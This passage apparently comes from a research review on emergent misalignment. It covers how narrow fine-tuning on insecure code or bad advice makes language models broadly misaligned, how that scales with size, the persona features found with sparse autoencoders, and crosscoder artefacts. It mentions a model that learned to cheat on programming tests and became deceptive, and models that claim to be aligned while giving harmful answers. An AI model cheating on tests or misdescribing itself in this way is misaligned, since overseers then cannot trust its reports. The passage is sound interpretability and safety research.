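| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
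| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect with either seed. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, including GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion parameters is only an outside estimate. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

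The proposed threshold is around 200 billion parameters, because only two models had consistent results that were significant on both seeds, and both are above that size. But the average effect was larger in Llama-3.1-70B than in Qwen3-235B (1.53 against 1.12), so the threshold depends on the test of significance. It also depends on how parameters are counted. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Each uses fewer than 40 billion parameters per token, so by that count both would be smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

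Larger models may also look more susceptible partly because the same number of training steps takes them further past the point where they have learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without any significant misalignment. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and preserved nearly all its skill at the task.

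*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Its two most recent models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. The correlation with insecure code comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, so this result does not directly contradict it. The result suggests that among smaller models, differences in training can matter more than differences in size.

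### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence of what emergent misalignment changes inside a frontier-size model. It compares GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, recorded on pretraining text. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features that rose most, they selected the ten that most strongly affected misalignment when used for steering.

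The strongest of the ten features was named the toxic persona feature. It activated on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chats it activated on jailbreaks that have the model play a character. Several of the other nine activated on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This feature's activation had also increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. OpenAI's researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to represent toxic characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these representations because they make bad advice more probable. On this account, the model becomes misaligned more generally because the same characters also say other harmful things.

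On this account, fine-tuning reuses an existing mechanism, here in a model far larger than those in the circuit studies. Two other results from the same work support this. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training can't have created the structure responsible. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had built an elaborate new mechanism.

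The feature's activation does not always match the model's behaviour, though. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. A rise in activation could therefore serve as an early warning, but it does not by itself show that a model has become broadly misaligned.

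### Do smaller models use the same features?

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models smaller than GPT-4o. According to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, Turner and colleagues produced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14B model, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. In some experiments, Turner and colleagues made only a rank-1 update to a single weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that made an aligned model misaligned. Removing that direction from several differently trained models made them less misaligned.

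Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied OpenAI's method to four open models. They fine-tuned two versions of each, one on harmful answers and one on good answers about the same subject, and compared how active each feature was in the two. This removes changes that any training on, say, medical questions would cause. The table gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned after harmful training:

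| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. One feature in Gemma 3 27B closely resembled GPT-4o's toxic persona feature and activated on attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil". Steering an aligned model with this feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had.

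The similarity to GPT-4o is real, but it partly reflects how Vetter and colleagues chose the features. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features, and they gave priority to categories that earlier work had found, which made the four models more likely to resemble GPT-4o. However, in the three models for which they report the comparison (all but Gemma 3 27B), the chosen features caused much more misalignment than random features from the same lists.

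The models also differed in ways that did not closely follow their size. Steering worked best in the two Gemma models and worst in Qwen and Llama, although Gemma 2 9B is only slightly larger than those two. In Gemma 2, three features each produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and each produced a different kind, from declarations of world domination to rigid views about gender. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reverse it in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may therefore have relied on other features in those models, even though these could produce the same behaviour.

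There is also no single misaligned persona to compare every model against. Within GPT-4o, insecure code and different kinds of bad advice activated different combinations of features. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also found that, depending on the training data, some versions of Qwen 2.5 32B described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers, and others described themselves as misaligned. A difference between a small and a large model could therefore come from the data rather than from size.

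A stronger test is to remove the structure before fine-tuning can use it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The removal cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The evidence supports a similar type of mechanism in GPT-4o and in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, but without the same experiment at other sizes, it does not show that the mechanism is equally important in all of them.

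### What feature comparisons can miss or invent

The GPT-4o study used an autoencoder that was trained before the harmful fine-tuning and then kept fixed, so it could describe the tuned model only in terms of features it already contained. A new feature created by fine-tuning would appear as unexplained activity or as a mixture of old features. The method is therefore good at detecting reused features but poor at detecting new ones. OpenAI's researchers considered this acceptable for brief fine-tuning, but suggested that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

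A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at once. For a base model and its chat version, it reconstructs both sets of activations from the same feature strengths f:

$\hat{x}_{base} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}_{chat} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat}$

Each feature j has a separate direction d in each model. The relative lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

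$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right)$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, 0 means only the base model uses it, and 1 means only the chat model does. Features near 1 look like ones fine-tuning created.

Many features that look new in a chat model already exist in its base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traced the problem to the L1 penalty, a standard way of keeping most features inactive. A crosscoder gives each feature a direction in each model, and the penalty grows with the length of each direction. If a feature for apologies is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, keeping the base direction improves the reconstruction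 only slightly. The penalty can then shrink that direction to zero, which makes the feature look as if it exists only in the chat model. A crosscoder can also learn separate features for the same concept in the two models, which makes each feature look specific to one model.

The researchers tested for such cases by checking whether a supposedly new feature helped to explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text and so does not penalise length. They compared the 3,176 features that appeared only in the chat model in the original crosscoder with the 3,176 most chat-specific features from the BatchTopK version. More of the BatchTopK features proved to be specific to the chat model, however strict the test. They saw similar effects in chat versions of Llama 3 and in models tuned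 for reasoning and medical knowledge.

These biases could affect comparisons between model sizes. A fixed dictionary could make fine-tuning seem to reuse existing features at every size, while an L1 crosscoder could make it seem to create new ones. If the crosscoder bias were worse in larger models, for example because their crosscoders left more activity unexplained, fine-tuning would appear to create more new features as models grew.

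### A comparison that open models allow

The Gemma 3 models would allow a more careful comparison, because Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 suite includes autoencoders for both the base and instruction-tuned versions at all five sizes. The suite does not include crosscoders for comparing the two versions. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one part of the suite, lists crosscoders only for base models, and these connect features across layers of the same network.

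Researchers could train BatchTopK crosscoders on each pair of base and tuned Gemma 3 models, then count the features that remain specific to the tuned model after checking for artefacts. Google's instruction tuning may differ between sizes, so researchers would also need to fine-tune every base model in the same way on the same data, and stop when each had learned the task equally well. Removing matched features during that training would show whether models of every size depend on them. The largest Gemma 3 model, at 27 billion parameters, is only about a seventh of GPT-4o's estimated size, so a trend across the family would have to continue well beyond that size to apply to a frontier model.
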